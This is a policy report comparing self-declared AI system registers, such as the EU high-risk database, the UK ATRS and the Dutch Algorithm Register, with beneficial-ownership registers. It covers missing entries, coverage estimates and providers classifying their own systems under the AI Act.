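# Unverified entries in AI registers and the lessons of company ownership registers

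## What AI registers and company ownership registers record

An AI register is an official list of AI systems or algorithms in use or on sale, with a description of each. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020, and national governments followed. Soizic Pénicaud and the group IA Ciudadana found 34 registers in the European Union by 2025, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026).

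Company ownership registers, which are slightly older, record the beneficial owner of a company, the living person who ultimately owns or controls it, regardless of whose name is on the shares. The UK has kept a public register of "people with significant control" over companies (the PSC register) since 2016.

Organisations usually write their own entries in both AI registers and company ownership registers. For example, a police force describes its own software, and a company names its owners. In this report, the declarant is the organisation that submits such an entry, and the registrar is the body that runs the register. A self-declared entry contains information from the declarant that nobody else has checked.

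In 2022 the UK government's AI register published an entry for the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment Tool (DARAT) of the Hampshire and Thames Valley police, software meant to help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) found that the entry gave the tool's purpose, scope and data sources and listed 46 risk factors. It contained no impact assessment, only a promise to complete one before deployment.

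A PSC entry is much shorter. A typical one would state that Jane Carter (an invented person), born in March 1971, is British, lives in England and holds more than 25% but not more than 50% of the shares. It would also give a correspondence address and the date her control began. Someone with the share certificates and the contracts behind them could usually establish whether each item is correct. The DARAT entry is mostly prose about how a piece of software works, and an outsider would need the software to test it.

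How far a reader can trust a register depends on its coverage and accuracy. Coverage is the share of required systems or companies that appear in the register. Accuracy is the share of entries, or of fields in them, that are true and current. Suppose the law requires 1,000 systems to be in a register, 600 are there, and 540 of the 600 entries are correct. Coverage is 60% and accuracy is 90%. An official who looks up one of the 1,000 systems at random then has a 54% chance (0.6 × 0.9) of finding a correct entry. A registrar can estimate accuracy by checking some of the entries it holds. Coverage is harder to estimate because the register has no record of the 400 missing systems. Entries can also go out of date. Pi and colleagues found that by 2025 nobody had updated the DARAT entry, although the tool had gone on hold.

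### The main AI registers

The most ambitious AI register, the EU's database of high-risk AI systems, does not exist yet. Article 71 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk, requires the European Commission to set up and maintain it. The database will cover systems in Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses in areas such as schools, law enforcement and the management of workers. Under Article 49, the provider, roughly the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, must register itself and the system before the system goes on the market or into service. A public authority that uses such a system must also register its use. Private users need not, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database make clear. A provider that concludes its Annex III system is not high-risk must still register it. AI in critical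 infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply, goes into national registers instead.

Annex VIII sets out the fields, which the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces as they now stand. A provider gives:

- its name and contact details, and the trade name of the system;
- the intended purpose, and a "basic and concise" description of the data the system uses and how it operates;
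- whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled, and in which member states;
- the certificate from an outside assessor, where the law requires one;
- its own declaration that the system conforms to the Act, and the instructions for use.

A public authority adds summaries of its fundamental rights impact assessment and, where one is required, its data protection impact assessment. Providers and authorities enter this information themselves and must keep it up to date. Article 71 makes the Commission responsible for running the database and providing technical support, but does not require it to check the entries.

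Most of the database will be public. Entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. This section will hold less detail than the public one. Article 49 omits the description of data and operating logic from these entries, along with the certificate, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. Police or border authorities that register their use of a system also do not have to supply summaries of their impact assessments. For some of the most intrusive uses of AI, a supervisor will find the system's name, purpose and status and who is responsible for it, but will have to get the rest elsewhere.

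The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI embedded in regulated products, such as toys, lifts or medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. The August 2028 date matters little for the database, because Article 49 covers Annex III systems, not AI embedded in regulated products.

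The amending law also left the registration article unchanged. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, pointed out that the duty to register could therefore have applied since 2 August 2026, although the Commission plans to open the database only in the second half of 2027. On that reading, companies must register in a database that is not yet open, and the rules that define "high-risk" do not apply until December 2027.

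The UK's register, which is already running, uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a common template with which public bodies describe their algorithmic tools. The government launched the standard in November 2021 as a voluntary scheme and made it mandatory for central departments and some other public bodies in February 2024. It covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect people. About a tenth of them are simple rule-based classification systems. Pi and colleagues counted fewer than ten entries in 2022 and roughly eighty by 2025. The mandate is government policy, not statute. A senior official in each organisation is responsible for its entries, and no regulator reviews them.

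The Netherlands opened its national Algorithm Register in December 2022 with the stated aim of letting citizens "critically monitor and question the government". Registration is voluntary. The template's four parts cover general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata. Peljto and colleagues note that it has no dedicated field for training data, only a free-text box for "data", where whoever fills it in may or may not separate training data from the data the system processes day to day.

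China's filing system, known as Beian, differs from these on almost every point. Companies must file, in practice, for every AI service open to the public, from chatbots to image generators. A company submits detailed documents, including an assessment of its own algorithm's security, and may not launch the service until the regulator has accepted them. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that acts as registrar, publishes very little of this material. It releases approved filings in batches as Word files, which list each algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, the main purpose and a filing number. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations as of November 2025, with about two thirds of the entries for generative AI services.

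In the United States, each federal agency publishes an inventory of its own uses of AI. A presidential order required this in December 2020, and Congress made it law two years later. The combined inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses, excluding those of intelligence agencies. Canada has the newest register, the federal government's first, which launched in November 2025 with more than 400 systems. Like the British and Dutch registers, the American and Canadian ones cover the government's own use of AI. Until the EU database opens, none of these registers outside China covers the AI that private companies use on their customers or staff.

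### Registers of beneficial owners

Governments created ownership registers because people can easily hide behind companies. A company can own property, hold a bank account and bid for public contracts, but for most of their history company registers recorded only its directors and legal shareholders. A legal shareholder may be another company in another country, or a nominee who holds the shares for someone else. Money launderers, corrupt officials and tax evaders have used chains of companies and nominees for decades, and investigators who follow one often find that it ends in a jurisdiction where the authorities do not respond to inquiries.

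At the 2013 summit in Northern Ireland, G8 leaders promised to find out who really owned companies. The UK went further than most and decided to publish this information. Parliament passed the legislation in 2015, and companies began filing in 2016. A 2015 EU directive also required every member state to set up its own central register.

Such a register needs a rule for who counts as an owner, usually a threshold of 25%. A person must appear in the PSC register if they hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of its directors, or exercise "significant influence or control" in some other way. The threshold is clear, so owners can tell in advance whether they will exceed it. Four siblings who own a quarter each do not, so none of them has to appear on that ground. If no other ground applies, the company can truthfully declare that it has no person with significant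 control, and its declaration would look the same as a false one.

Companies House, the agency that registers UK companies, ran the PSC register, and for most of the register's life it had no power to question what it received. It had to accept any form that was complete and in the proper format. It gained the power to query and reject filings that looked wrong only in March 2024, under an act of 2023. For nearly eight years, one of the world's most open ownership registers consisted of self-declared entries about millions of companies. Anyone could search them for free, and journalists, banks, campaigners and the police all did. The register is the nearest thing to a long trial of the model that most AI registers have since adopted.

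### Three uses of a register

People who argue about whether registers work often have different purposes in mind, and an entry that is good enough for one purpose may be useless for another.

The oldest purpose of a register is to tell the public, including residents, journalists and patients, that a system exists, what it is for and whom to ask about it. Even an entry with little detail can do some of this. Anyone who read the DARAT record learned that two police forces planned to use software to score the risk of domestic abuse, and could start asking questions. Amnesty International UK used register entries in this way for a 2025 investigation of police algorithms. Critics doubt this benefit. Peljto and colleagues review work on the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers by Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who warn of "ethics theater", in which the mere existence of a register persuades people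 that somebody is overseeing the systems. The seriousness of this problem depends a good deal on whether readers know that nobody has checked the entries.

A register can also give authorities a picture of a whole sector. Pi and colleagues argue that the entries taken together can be informative even when single entries are vague, and their Chinese data partly support this. The filings show that 76% of the registered organisations have only one registered algorithm, that Tencent has the most with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23, and that registrations surged from mid-2023 as generative AI spread. DeepSeek appeared in a June 2024 batch, seven months before its language model made it famous. But it had only two entries, and an official could not have learned from a count of filings that those two deserved more attention than Tencent's 33.

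A further condition is that errors and gaps fall more or less at random, in which case they do little harm to a statistical picture. This cannot be tested with the Chinese data. If the operators of the riskiest systems are also the most likely to stay out of the register or to describe their systems blandly, the picture will be wrong about the systems an authority most needs to know about, and more entries will not correct it.

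The most demanding use of a register is to support a decision about one system: whether it may launch, whether to send inspectors, or whether to suspend it after an accident. The official making that decision needs the system's entry to be accurate at that time in the relevant fields, and average accuracy across the register doesn't help. Pi and colleagues conclude that this kind of oversight depends on a duty to register, verification, and consequences for those who fail to comply. China's system formally has all three, though outsiders cannot see how thoroughly the regulator examines what it receives. The UK's has only the duty to register. Some researchers also want to connect registers to incident reports, so that a regulator who learns of a harm can trace it to a particular system. The usefulness of that link would depend on the accuracy of the system's entry.

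Legislators seldom choose between these purposes. The preamble to the European Union's amending law of 2026 calls it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" that the database include even systems whose providers consider them not high-risk. The same self-declared entries are therefore meant to serve both inspectors and citizens. The PSC register also had several uses. Campaigners could browse it, analysts could count how many companies had owners abroad, and banks could look up a single customer before opening an account, all using the same unchecked forms.

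A register can be used to inform the public, map a sector, or support a decision about one system, and unverified entries may be adequate for only some of these uses. Where they fall short, the remedy depends on whether entries are missing or wrong.

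## Missing entries and how to count them

An entry is missing when a system or company that belongs in a register is not there. If "belongs" means that the law requires registration, entries are missing because some declarants knowingly refuse to register, and others do not know about the duty or do not realise what they are running. For example, an employer may not realise that an update to its recruitment software added a tool that scores applicants.

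If the register's purpose determines which entries count as missing, some missing entries break no rule. The law may fail to cover cases that it should expose. Peljto and colleagues report a worry that the AI Act's definition of AI leaves out simple rule-based systems, including ones that decide who is eligible for a benefit. Or legislators may have exempted some cases on purpose, as the United States did for its intelligence agencies' uses of AI.

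The remedy for a missing entry depends on why it is missing. A letter may be enough for a declarant that did not know it had to register, but useless against one that refuses. Only legislators can close a gap in the register's scope, and a justified exemption needs no remedy. But someone who searches a register and finds nothing cannot tell which cause applies, or whether there was anything to register.

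### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the best-studied case of this ambiguity in AI. It covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs or promotions. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it every year for unequal results by sex and race. They must also post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell candidates about the tool. The city keeps no central register of these audits, but a posted audit works much like a register entry because it shows the public that a particular employer uses a particular tool.

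The duty applies only where the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices.

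It would be easy to conclude that 95% of employers broke the law, but the study gives seven possible reasons why an employer had posted nothing the students could find. The employer may:

- use no such tool;
- not know about the law;
- have decided that its tool falls outside the law;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit and withhold it;
- notify candidates by email or post;
- have put the documents somewhere obscure.

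Only some missing entries are breaches. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for situations in which an investigator can count the employers that comply but cannot tell what share they make up of all employers with a duty to do so. The list of 391 employers could not be used to calculate that share because it included possible users of hiring tools, rather than only employers known to use tools covered by the law.

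The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two sent audits, and one said it used hiring tools elsewhere but had not used them for New York jobs. The 23 may all have been right, but their answers were self-declared, and employers confident of their legal position were probably the most likely to reply.

There are signs that the missing audits are worse than the published ones. American regulators use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the most successful group's rate. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below that level, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to post the results. One employer took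 down an audit with two ratios below four fifths and did not answer when the researchers asked why. Employers have a motive to hide bad results, since rejected applicants could use them in discrimination cases. This does not prove that employers withheld bad audits on a large scale, but the published audits alone probably make hiring tools look better than they are.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search, which did not settle the matter. The team spent hundreds of hours between July 2023 and November 2024 and beyond looking for every audit under the law. They found 116, in 44 reports, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of this software falls outside the law's definition, so the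 gap between the two figures does not measure how many companies broke the law. Employers published their audits in many different places and often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. A central register would at least have let researchers know what employers had published.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints to enforce the law, but an applicant who never learns of a tool cannot complain about it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called the first two years of enforcement ineffective. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It also reports that the department found one problem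 in 32 posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

Those figures cover only audits that employers had posted, so they don't show how many of the employers that posted none should have done so. The department has since agreed to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. If it includes employers that posted no audit, it could start to distinguish those that have no tool from those that hide one.

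City agencies' use of AI raises the same difficulty. In a 2026 follow-up audit, the Comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools and relied on the agencies to report them (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. But the share of tools that are listed can fall even as the number listed rises, if agencies adopt tools faster than they report them.

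### Overseas companies and the land register

Researchers can count missing entries much more easily when another source already lists those who must register. For example, the UK's Register of Overseas Entities, which opened in August 2022 after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, requires foreign companies that own land in the UK to register with Companies House and name their beneficial owners. The same companies appear in the records of HM Land Registry, which cover land ownership in England and Wales. Buyers have a strong reason to be in those records because their legal title depends on them.

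Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023), in *Catch me if you can*, compared the two. They found 5,500 foreign owners in the land records that they could not match with any company in the Register of Overseas Entities. To find out how many of these had broken the law, they removed the innocent explanations one at a time:

- About 300 had acquired their land before 1999 and were exempt. The Land Registry did not require a company's country of incorporation before then, so officials could not have enforced a duty on these owners reliably.
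- Up to 800 had sold their land, but the land records might still list them.
- Up to 1,100 had registered under a slightly different name, or with a typing error, and the matching software had missed them.

The last figure came from a manual check. The researchers drew a random sample of 100 unmatched owners, left out the pre-1999 cases, searched for each one, and found 13 in the register. Extrapolating to all the unmatched owners suggests about 700 missed matches, with a 95% confidence interval from 400 to 1,100.

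Between about 3,400 and 4,900 companies had failed to register, or 12% to 17% of all overseas companies that own land in England and Wales. The lower figure is the result of making the largest deductions for outdated land records and missed matches, and is approximate because the published components are rounded. The higher figure is based on no outdated land records and only 300 missed matches. Some owners may have been dissolved companies that never disposed of their land, a group the researchers could not count.

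The study also counted 152,000 properties held by overseas companies, and the London School of Economics summarised the results in *Over two thirds of properties held by overseas shell companies remain anonymous* (2023). For 10% of the properties, the owner company could not be found in the register. For a further 25%, the company was there but essential information about its owners was missing, even for the authorities. The public lacked essential information on 71% of the properties, mainly because of trusts. They could not see trust information in the register, and some trustees did not have to supply it at all.

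LSE attributed 87% of the missing or inaccessible information to the government's choices about the law's scope. Companies that appeared to have broken the duty to register owned between 9,000 and 13,000 properties, or 6% to 9% of the total. Prosecuting all of these companies would therefore not have revealed most of the hidden owners.

However, the 87% may be somewhat too high, because it appears to include companies that registered and stated they had no beneficial owner. Entries for 2,300 companies listed no owner, and Advani and colleagues warn that some of these companies may have had one.

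The think tank Tax Policy Associates repeated the comparison in *Who secretly owns Britain?* (2026). It analysed nearly 100,000 properties, worth very roughly £460 billion, and found no disclosed human owner behind 44% of them. The company that owned the property had not registered in 8% of all cases, named another foreign company as its owner in 5%, claimed to have no owner in 10%, and named only trustees in 21%. The 44% is not directly comparable with the 71% from three years earlier, because the two studies sort the cases differently. For instance, Tax Policy Associates counts a property as disclosed when the entry names a UK company, though it warns that some trusts use UK companies to prevent the owner from being traced.

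The unregistered group also includes more than 1,000 plots owned by one company in Singapore, whose directors went to prison for fraud. Counting by company would make the problem look smaller than counting by property.

The share of properties with an unregistered owner fell from 9% among those bought before 2023 to 1% among those bought in 2025. Tax Policy Associates attributes the fall to conveyancers and lenders, who remind buyers of the duty to register or insist on it. But the share whose owners claimed to have no beneficial owner rose from 9% to 19%. The think tank suspects that weak enforcement has encouraged false statements. A change in the kind of buyer, such as more purchases by funds with many investors, could also explain part of the rise.

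One remedy that AI registers could easily adopt is to ask every organisation to either register its systems or sign a nil return, a statement that it has nothing to register. An organisation that didn't reply would then be in breach, and one that replied but hid a system would have to make a false statement. But the British figures suggest that some declarants may be willing to do that, and a nil return is hard to disprove without looking inside the organisation.

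An entry can also omit a company's true owner. In *50,000 UK companies are unlawfully hiding their true owners* (2025), Tax Policy Associates searched the PSC register for UK companies that had named a foreign company where the law requires a living person. It found 65,000, then removed cases that were probably lawful, such as subsidiaries of listed companies, which left about 50,000. It believes the vast majority of these break the law, though it could not check each one, and some of the owners counted as foreign were UK companies whose addresses contained typing errors.

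Refusal is only part of the explanation. The Companies House form accepted foreign companies without any warning, and Tax Policy Associates acknowledges that many people do not understand the rules. A better form might correct a good share of these entries at little cost, but it would do nothing about owners who want to stay hidden.

### Government AI registers

AI has no equivalent of a land register, so the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) made its own list. In 2024 it asked 70 central government organisations to report every AI system they used, were testing, or had tested in the past five years. All of them replied. The court's report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), counted 433 systems, of which 22 (5%) were in the national Algorithm Register.

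The 5% is a poor measure of non-compliance because registration was voluntary and government policy gave organisations until the end of 2025 to register their most consequential systems. Of the 433 systems, 167 were experiments still under way, 141 had ended and only 120 were in use. If all 22 registered systems were in use, the register covered 18% of the systems in use. The organisations rated 30 of their systems as high-risk. On these figures alone, the register could have contained between none and 22 (73%) of those 30.

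Even so, GroenLinks-PvdA members of the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament, later quoted the 5% as the share of high-risk systems in the register. Readers need to know what a coverage figure is a share of to interpret it.

The auditors' list also relied on what organisations declared. The auditors followed up on blank fields but did not check whether the answers were correct or complete, and they left out military systems and officials' private use of chatbots. One organisation told them that purchased software contains AI so often that the organisation could acquire an AI system without knowing. Such a system would be missing from both the auditors' list and the register. The count of 30 high-risk systems is also uncertain, because organisations have an incentive to understate their systems' risk.

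The register has since grown from 675 entries in January 2025 to 1,000 that September, according to a letter from the junior minister for digital affairs to the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (*Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). Ministries promised to register all their high-risk systems by the end of 2025, and the justice and asylum ministries told the Tweede Kamer that they were on course. The defence ministry said it knew of no high-risk algorithms in use, but some of its units had not finished looking, so a reader could not tell whether it had none or had not found them yet. The junior minister decided against a legal duty to register for the time being, but asked the government's internal auditors to test whether the register was complete. If the auditors inspect the organisations directly, they could find systems that a questionnaire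 misses.

Local government has larger gaps. A 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, reported by Peljto and colleagues, found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. A small municipality may have nothing to register, but municipalities do much the same work, such as paying benefits and issuing permits, so a registrar could compare each one with others of its size. If most towns of 50,000 people register software that helps to assess benefit claims, the registrar should ask any town that registers none whether it uses such software.

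The UK's register had roughly eighty entries in 2025, far fewer than the Dutch register or the American federal inventory. Both of those have a wider scope, which may account for much of the gap, but nobody can say how much without a separate list of the tools that British departments use.

### What could serve as an independent list for AI

To measure a register's coverage, a registrar needs a list that someone else compiled for another purpose and that declarants cannot easily avoid. The list can be incomplete. If it is a fair sample of the systems that should be registered, the share of the listed systems that appear in the register is an estimate of the register's coverage.

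Procurement records are the most obvious place to look for missing government systems. Public bodies publish many of their contracts, which usually name the supplier and the product. But procurement records would miss most of what an organisation builds for itself. The Dutch organisations were using or developing 287 systems, of which they had built 115 entirely in-house and bought only 83 from outside. Contracts may also not mention AI if it is one feature of a larger product or is added later in an update.

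App stores could help find consumer products that are missing from a register. They list each app's name, developer and description, so a registrar could compare the chatbots on sale with those in a register such as China's. They would be of little use for the EU's database of high-risk systems, because employers seldom rank applicants, and schools seldom grade pupils, through a public app.

Cloud companies know which customers rent computing power or pay to use an AI model. If the law required them to share that information, a registrar would learn which organisations to ask, but not what they use the model for. A model might sort job applications or draft newsletters, and one account may serve dozens of systems. Customer lists are also commercial secrets, so requiring companies to share them would need strong legal grounds. In New York, the client lists of companies that audit hiring tools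 might be more useful, because some of those auditors know of employers that paid for an audit and did not post it.

Incident reports, including complaints, court cases and press investigations, reveal systems that have caused visible trouble. An unregistered system in such a report is a strong lead for an inspector. However, these reports are a biased sample, because they favour systems that many people encounter and whose harm those people can recognise. A rejected job applicant, for example, often does not know that software was involved.

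Whatever the source, someone has to match its records to the register. Advani and colleagues had to rely on company names. A bill then before Parliament proposed that overseas companies report the official title number of each property, which would allow exact matches. AI systems will be harder to match, because a supplier may sell one model under several names and a customer may use another. Including the contract number and the supplier's company number in each register entry would save much of this work.

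### The two-list estimate

Two incomplete lists can be used to estimate the total number of systems, including those on neither list. Biologists count fish the same way. They mark the fish in a first catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Take an invented example. A register contains 80 AI systems. Researchers compile a separate list of 60 systems from procurement records, and 20 of them are also in the register. The register therefore contains a third of the researchers' list. If that list is typical of all the systems that should be there, the 80 entries are a third of the total, and the total is about 240. In general:

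total ≈ (systems in the register × systems on the other list) ÷ systems on both

The estimated total here is 80 × 60 ÷ 20 = 240 systems. The two lists together name 120 different systems, so an estimated 120 more are on neither. Because only 20 systems are on both lists, chance alone makes the total uncertain, and its rough 95% range is 165 to 315.

Mistakes in the lists can move the estimate further. If the researchers overlook five true matches because the names differ, they will count 15 systems on both lists and estimate 320. If 15 of the 60 systems on the second list had no duty to register and are not in the register, the correct estimate is 80 × 45 ÷ 20, or 180. Somebody still has to decide which systems on the second list fall under the duty, and this is the same ambiguity that the New York researchers could not resolve.

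A harder problem arises when both lists favour the same systems. The method assumes that being in the register does not change a system's chance of being on the researchers' list. Suppose instead that there are really 450 systems, 50 well known and 400 obscure. A well-known system has an 80% chance of being in the register and a 40% chance of being on the researchers' list. For an obscure system, both chances are 10%.

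| Systems | True number | In the register | On the other list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 50 | 40 | 20 | 16 | 50 |
| Obscure | 400 | 40 | 40 | 4 | 400 |
| All together | 450 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 240 |

The totals in the bottom row are the same as before, so the estimate is still 240, but it is now 210 too low. Most of the overlap comes from the well-known systems, so the register appears to cover 33% of all systems when it really covers 18%. Estimating the two groups separately would give the right answer, provided the researchers know which systems belong in which group. In practice, the estimate for the obscure systems would also be very uncertain because it rests on four matches.

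The estimate will be too high if organisations mainly register systems they build themselves while the other list contains only systems they buy, because few systems will appear on both lists. For AI, an estimate that is too low seems more likely, because a large budget or a newspaper story makes a system easier for researchers to find and also puts pressure on the organisation to register it. An estimate from two such lists is therefore best read as a minimum.

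A third list, made in a different way, can show whether the first two overlap suspiciously often. But adding more lists won't help count systems that their operators keep off every list. An inspector can find these only by going to the organisation and seeing what it runs.

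## When the operator decides whether its own system counts as high-risk

A system can also be absent from a register because its declarant decided that it did not belong there. The EU's AI Act and a Californian law both attach duties to "high-risk" systems, and both rely on self-classification, meaning that the organisation that builds or runs a system decides whether it is high-risk.

A provider can misclassify its system honestly, whereas a company that files a false owner usually knows the true one. The provider may describe its system accurately but still has to apply a vague test, such as whether the system "materially influences" a decision. Two honest providers of the same software could reach opposite answers, much as two employers can under New York's hiring law.

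Providers that misclassify their own systems will probably label them "not high-risk" too often rather than too rarely. Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system has to set up risk management, check its training data, write technical documentation and make sure that people can oversee the system. It avoids nearly all of this if it decides that the system is not high-risk. A provider that is unsure therefore has a reason to choose "not high-risk", and one that knows its system is high-risk can claim it was unsure if an official asks.

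### The exemption in Article 6

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, and only the listed uses count. A provider starts from its system's intended purpose, which the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke defines as the use that the provider itself describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If that purpose includes a listed use, such as selecting job applicants, Article 6(2) makes the system high-risk.

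Under Article 6(3), however, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, a system has to meet only one of the article's four conditions.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on all this by 2 February 2026. A draft appeared on 19 May, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines do not bind anyone, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but supervisors will probably follow them. The draft's examples suggest where the lines run:

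| Condition | Probably exempt | Probably not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling the documents in a visa file as more or less useful |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished report | Checking an official's decision and offering a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Spotting inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | Working out criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
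| Preparatory task | Finding the legal rules that bear on a benefit claim | Recommending what to do about the claim |

The Commission interprets all four conditions narrowly. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk label just by requiring a person to approve the output. Splitting a system into modules that each look harmless does not work either, because the Commission looks at what the modules do together. But a system that meets a condition is exempt even if some risk remains, and the provider does not have to assess that risk separately.

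None of the conditions exempts a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, finances, health or reliability. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, nor is estimating the risk of a shipment from its route and contents. A tool that checks hiring decisions for inconsistencies could meet the condition on patterns, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles them and stays high-risk. This exception probably covers many of the tools that matter most, because it is hard to rank applicants or score borrowers without evaluating them. However, the provider also decides whether its own system profiles anyone.

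Under Article 6(4), a provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and must register the system in the EU database. The Commission expects the assessment to describe the system's intended purpose and explain why it falls under Annex III, which exemption condition it meets and why, and why it does not profile people. National authorities can demand to see the document.

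The duties to document and register apply only if the provider accepts that its system has a use listed in Annex III. A provider that wants to avoid attention would therefore do better to deny the listed use than to claim the exemption.

### The dispute over registering exempt systems

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish the registration requirement for exempt systems. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both restored the requirement, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The three institutions agreed on 6 May 2026 to keep it but simplify the entry.

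The argument for abolishing the public entries was that they were an administrative burden. If providers classify their systems correctly, the exempt systems are the least dangerous in Annex III. Providers have to write an assessment of these systems anyway, and authorities can request it. On this view, a public entry gives no extra protection, and the paperwork could add up for a company with dozens of minor tools.

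The argument for registration is that it makes systems traceable. An authority can request an assessment only from a provider it knows about, and without an entry it may never learn that the system exists. In its draft guidelines, published less than two weeks after the deal, the Commission gives traceability as the purpose of the entry. It also encourages organisations buying a system to check the database to see whether the provider has claimed the exemption.

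The argument from burden depends on providers classifying their systems correctly, which is what an authority would want to check. Traceability therefore seems the stronger argument, and the legislators accepted it in principle. But the European Union's amending law removed two fields from the entry for an exempt system: a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the system is available. The entry still gives the provider's name and contact details, the system's trade name, its intended purpose and status, and the condition the provider relies on for the exemption.

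A reader will therefore learn that a provider considers its system "preparatory" but not why. An official in Portugal will not be able to tell from the entry whether the system is sold there. The work saved seems small compared with this loss of information, since a provider could have copied the summary from the assessment it must write anyway.

### How an authority can reopen the question

Article 80 lets a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, overrule the provider. If the authority has good reason to think a system the provider treated as exempt is high-risk, it evaluates the system against the conditions in Article 6(3). If the system does not meet them, the authority orders the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and take corrective action by a deadline. It can fine a provider that does not comply. The European Commission points out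 that the authority can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to get around the rules.

The authority first needs a reason to check a system, and complaints will probably supply few, as in New York. Article 80 also allows authorities to use the EU database in their checks, and a summary of the grounds would have let an official spot a weak argument without contacting anyone. The official now has to request the full assessment, which members of the public have no right to do. Article 6(4) lets authorities request it without prior suspicion, so losing the summary slows them down more than it limits their power.

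Intent to circumvent the rules will be difficult to prove, because a provider can reply that it read a vague condition differently. Unless the authority can disprove this, it will probably just order the provider to do what it should have done from the start. A provider with a plausible argument may therefore lose little by trying the exemption first. Clear examples in the final guidelines would weaken that defence for tools that resemble them.

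### Public bodies that rated their own systems

The exemption has no track record yet, but public bodies in the Netherlands and California have already rated their own systems. *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, the Netherlands Court of Audit's summary of its 2024 survey of central government, concludes that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. The organisations surveyed rated most of their systems "minimal risk". Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, said that a system with this rating does not have to meet all the requirements, and called for some form of oversight.

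The auditors identified a motive for misrating systems but did not measure how many ratings were wrong. Many may be right, because about two thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes, such as turning speech into text, and had no direct effect on citizens or businesses. But the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems, so some of the ratings cannot have been based on much analysis.

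The Californian evidence is stronger because journalists could compare the agencies' answers with systems already known to the public. According to the California Department of Technology's *AB 302 High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report* (2025), a state law of October 2023 requires a regular inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, including those that agencies have only proposed to use or buy. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces human discretion in decisions with "a legal or similarly significant effect". These include decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

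The department surveyed nearly 200 state bodies for the first inventory, and none declared a high-risk system. *State claims there’s zero high-risk AI in California government*, an article by the news organisation CalMatters, contrasts this with the state's known use of algorithms to predict whether prisoners would reoffend and its earlier use of predictive technology to deny unemployment benefits to 600,000 people.

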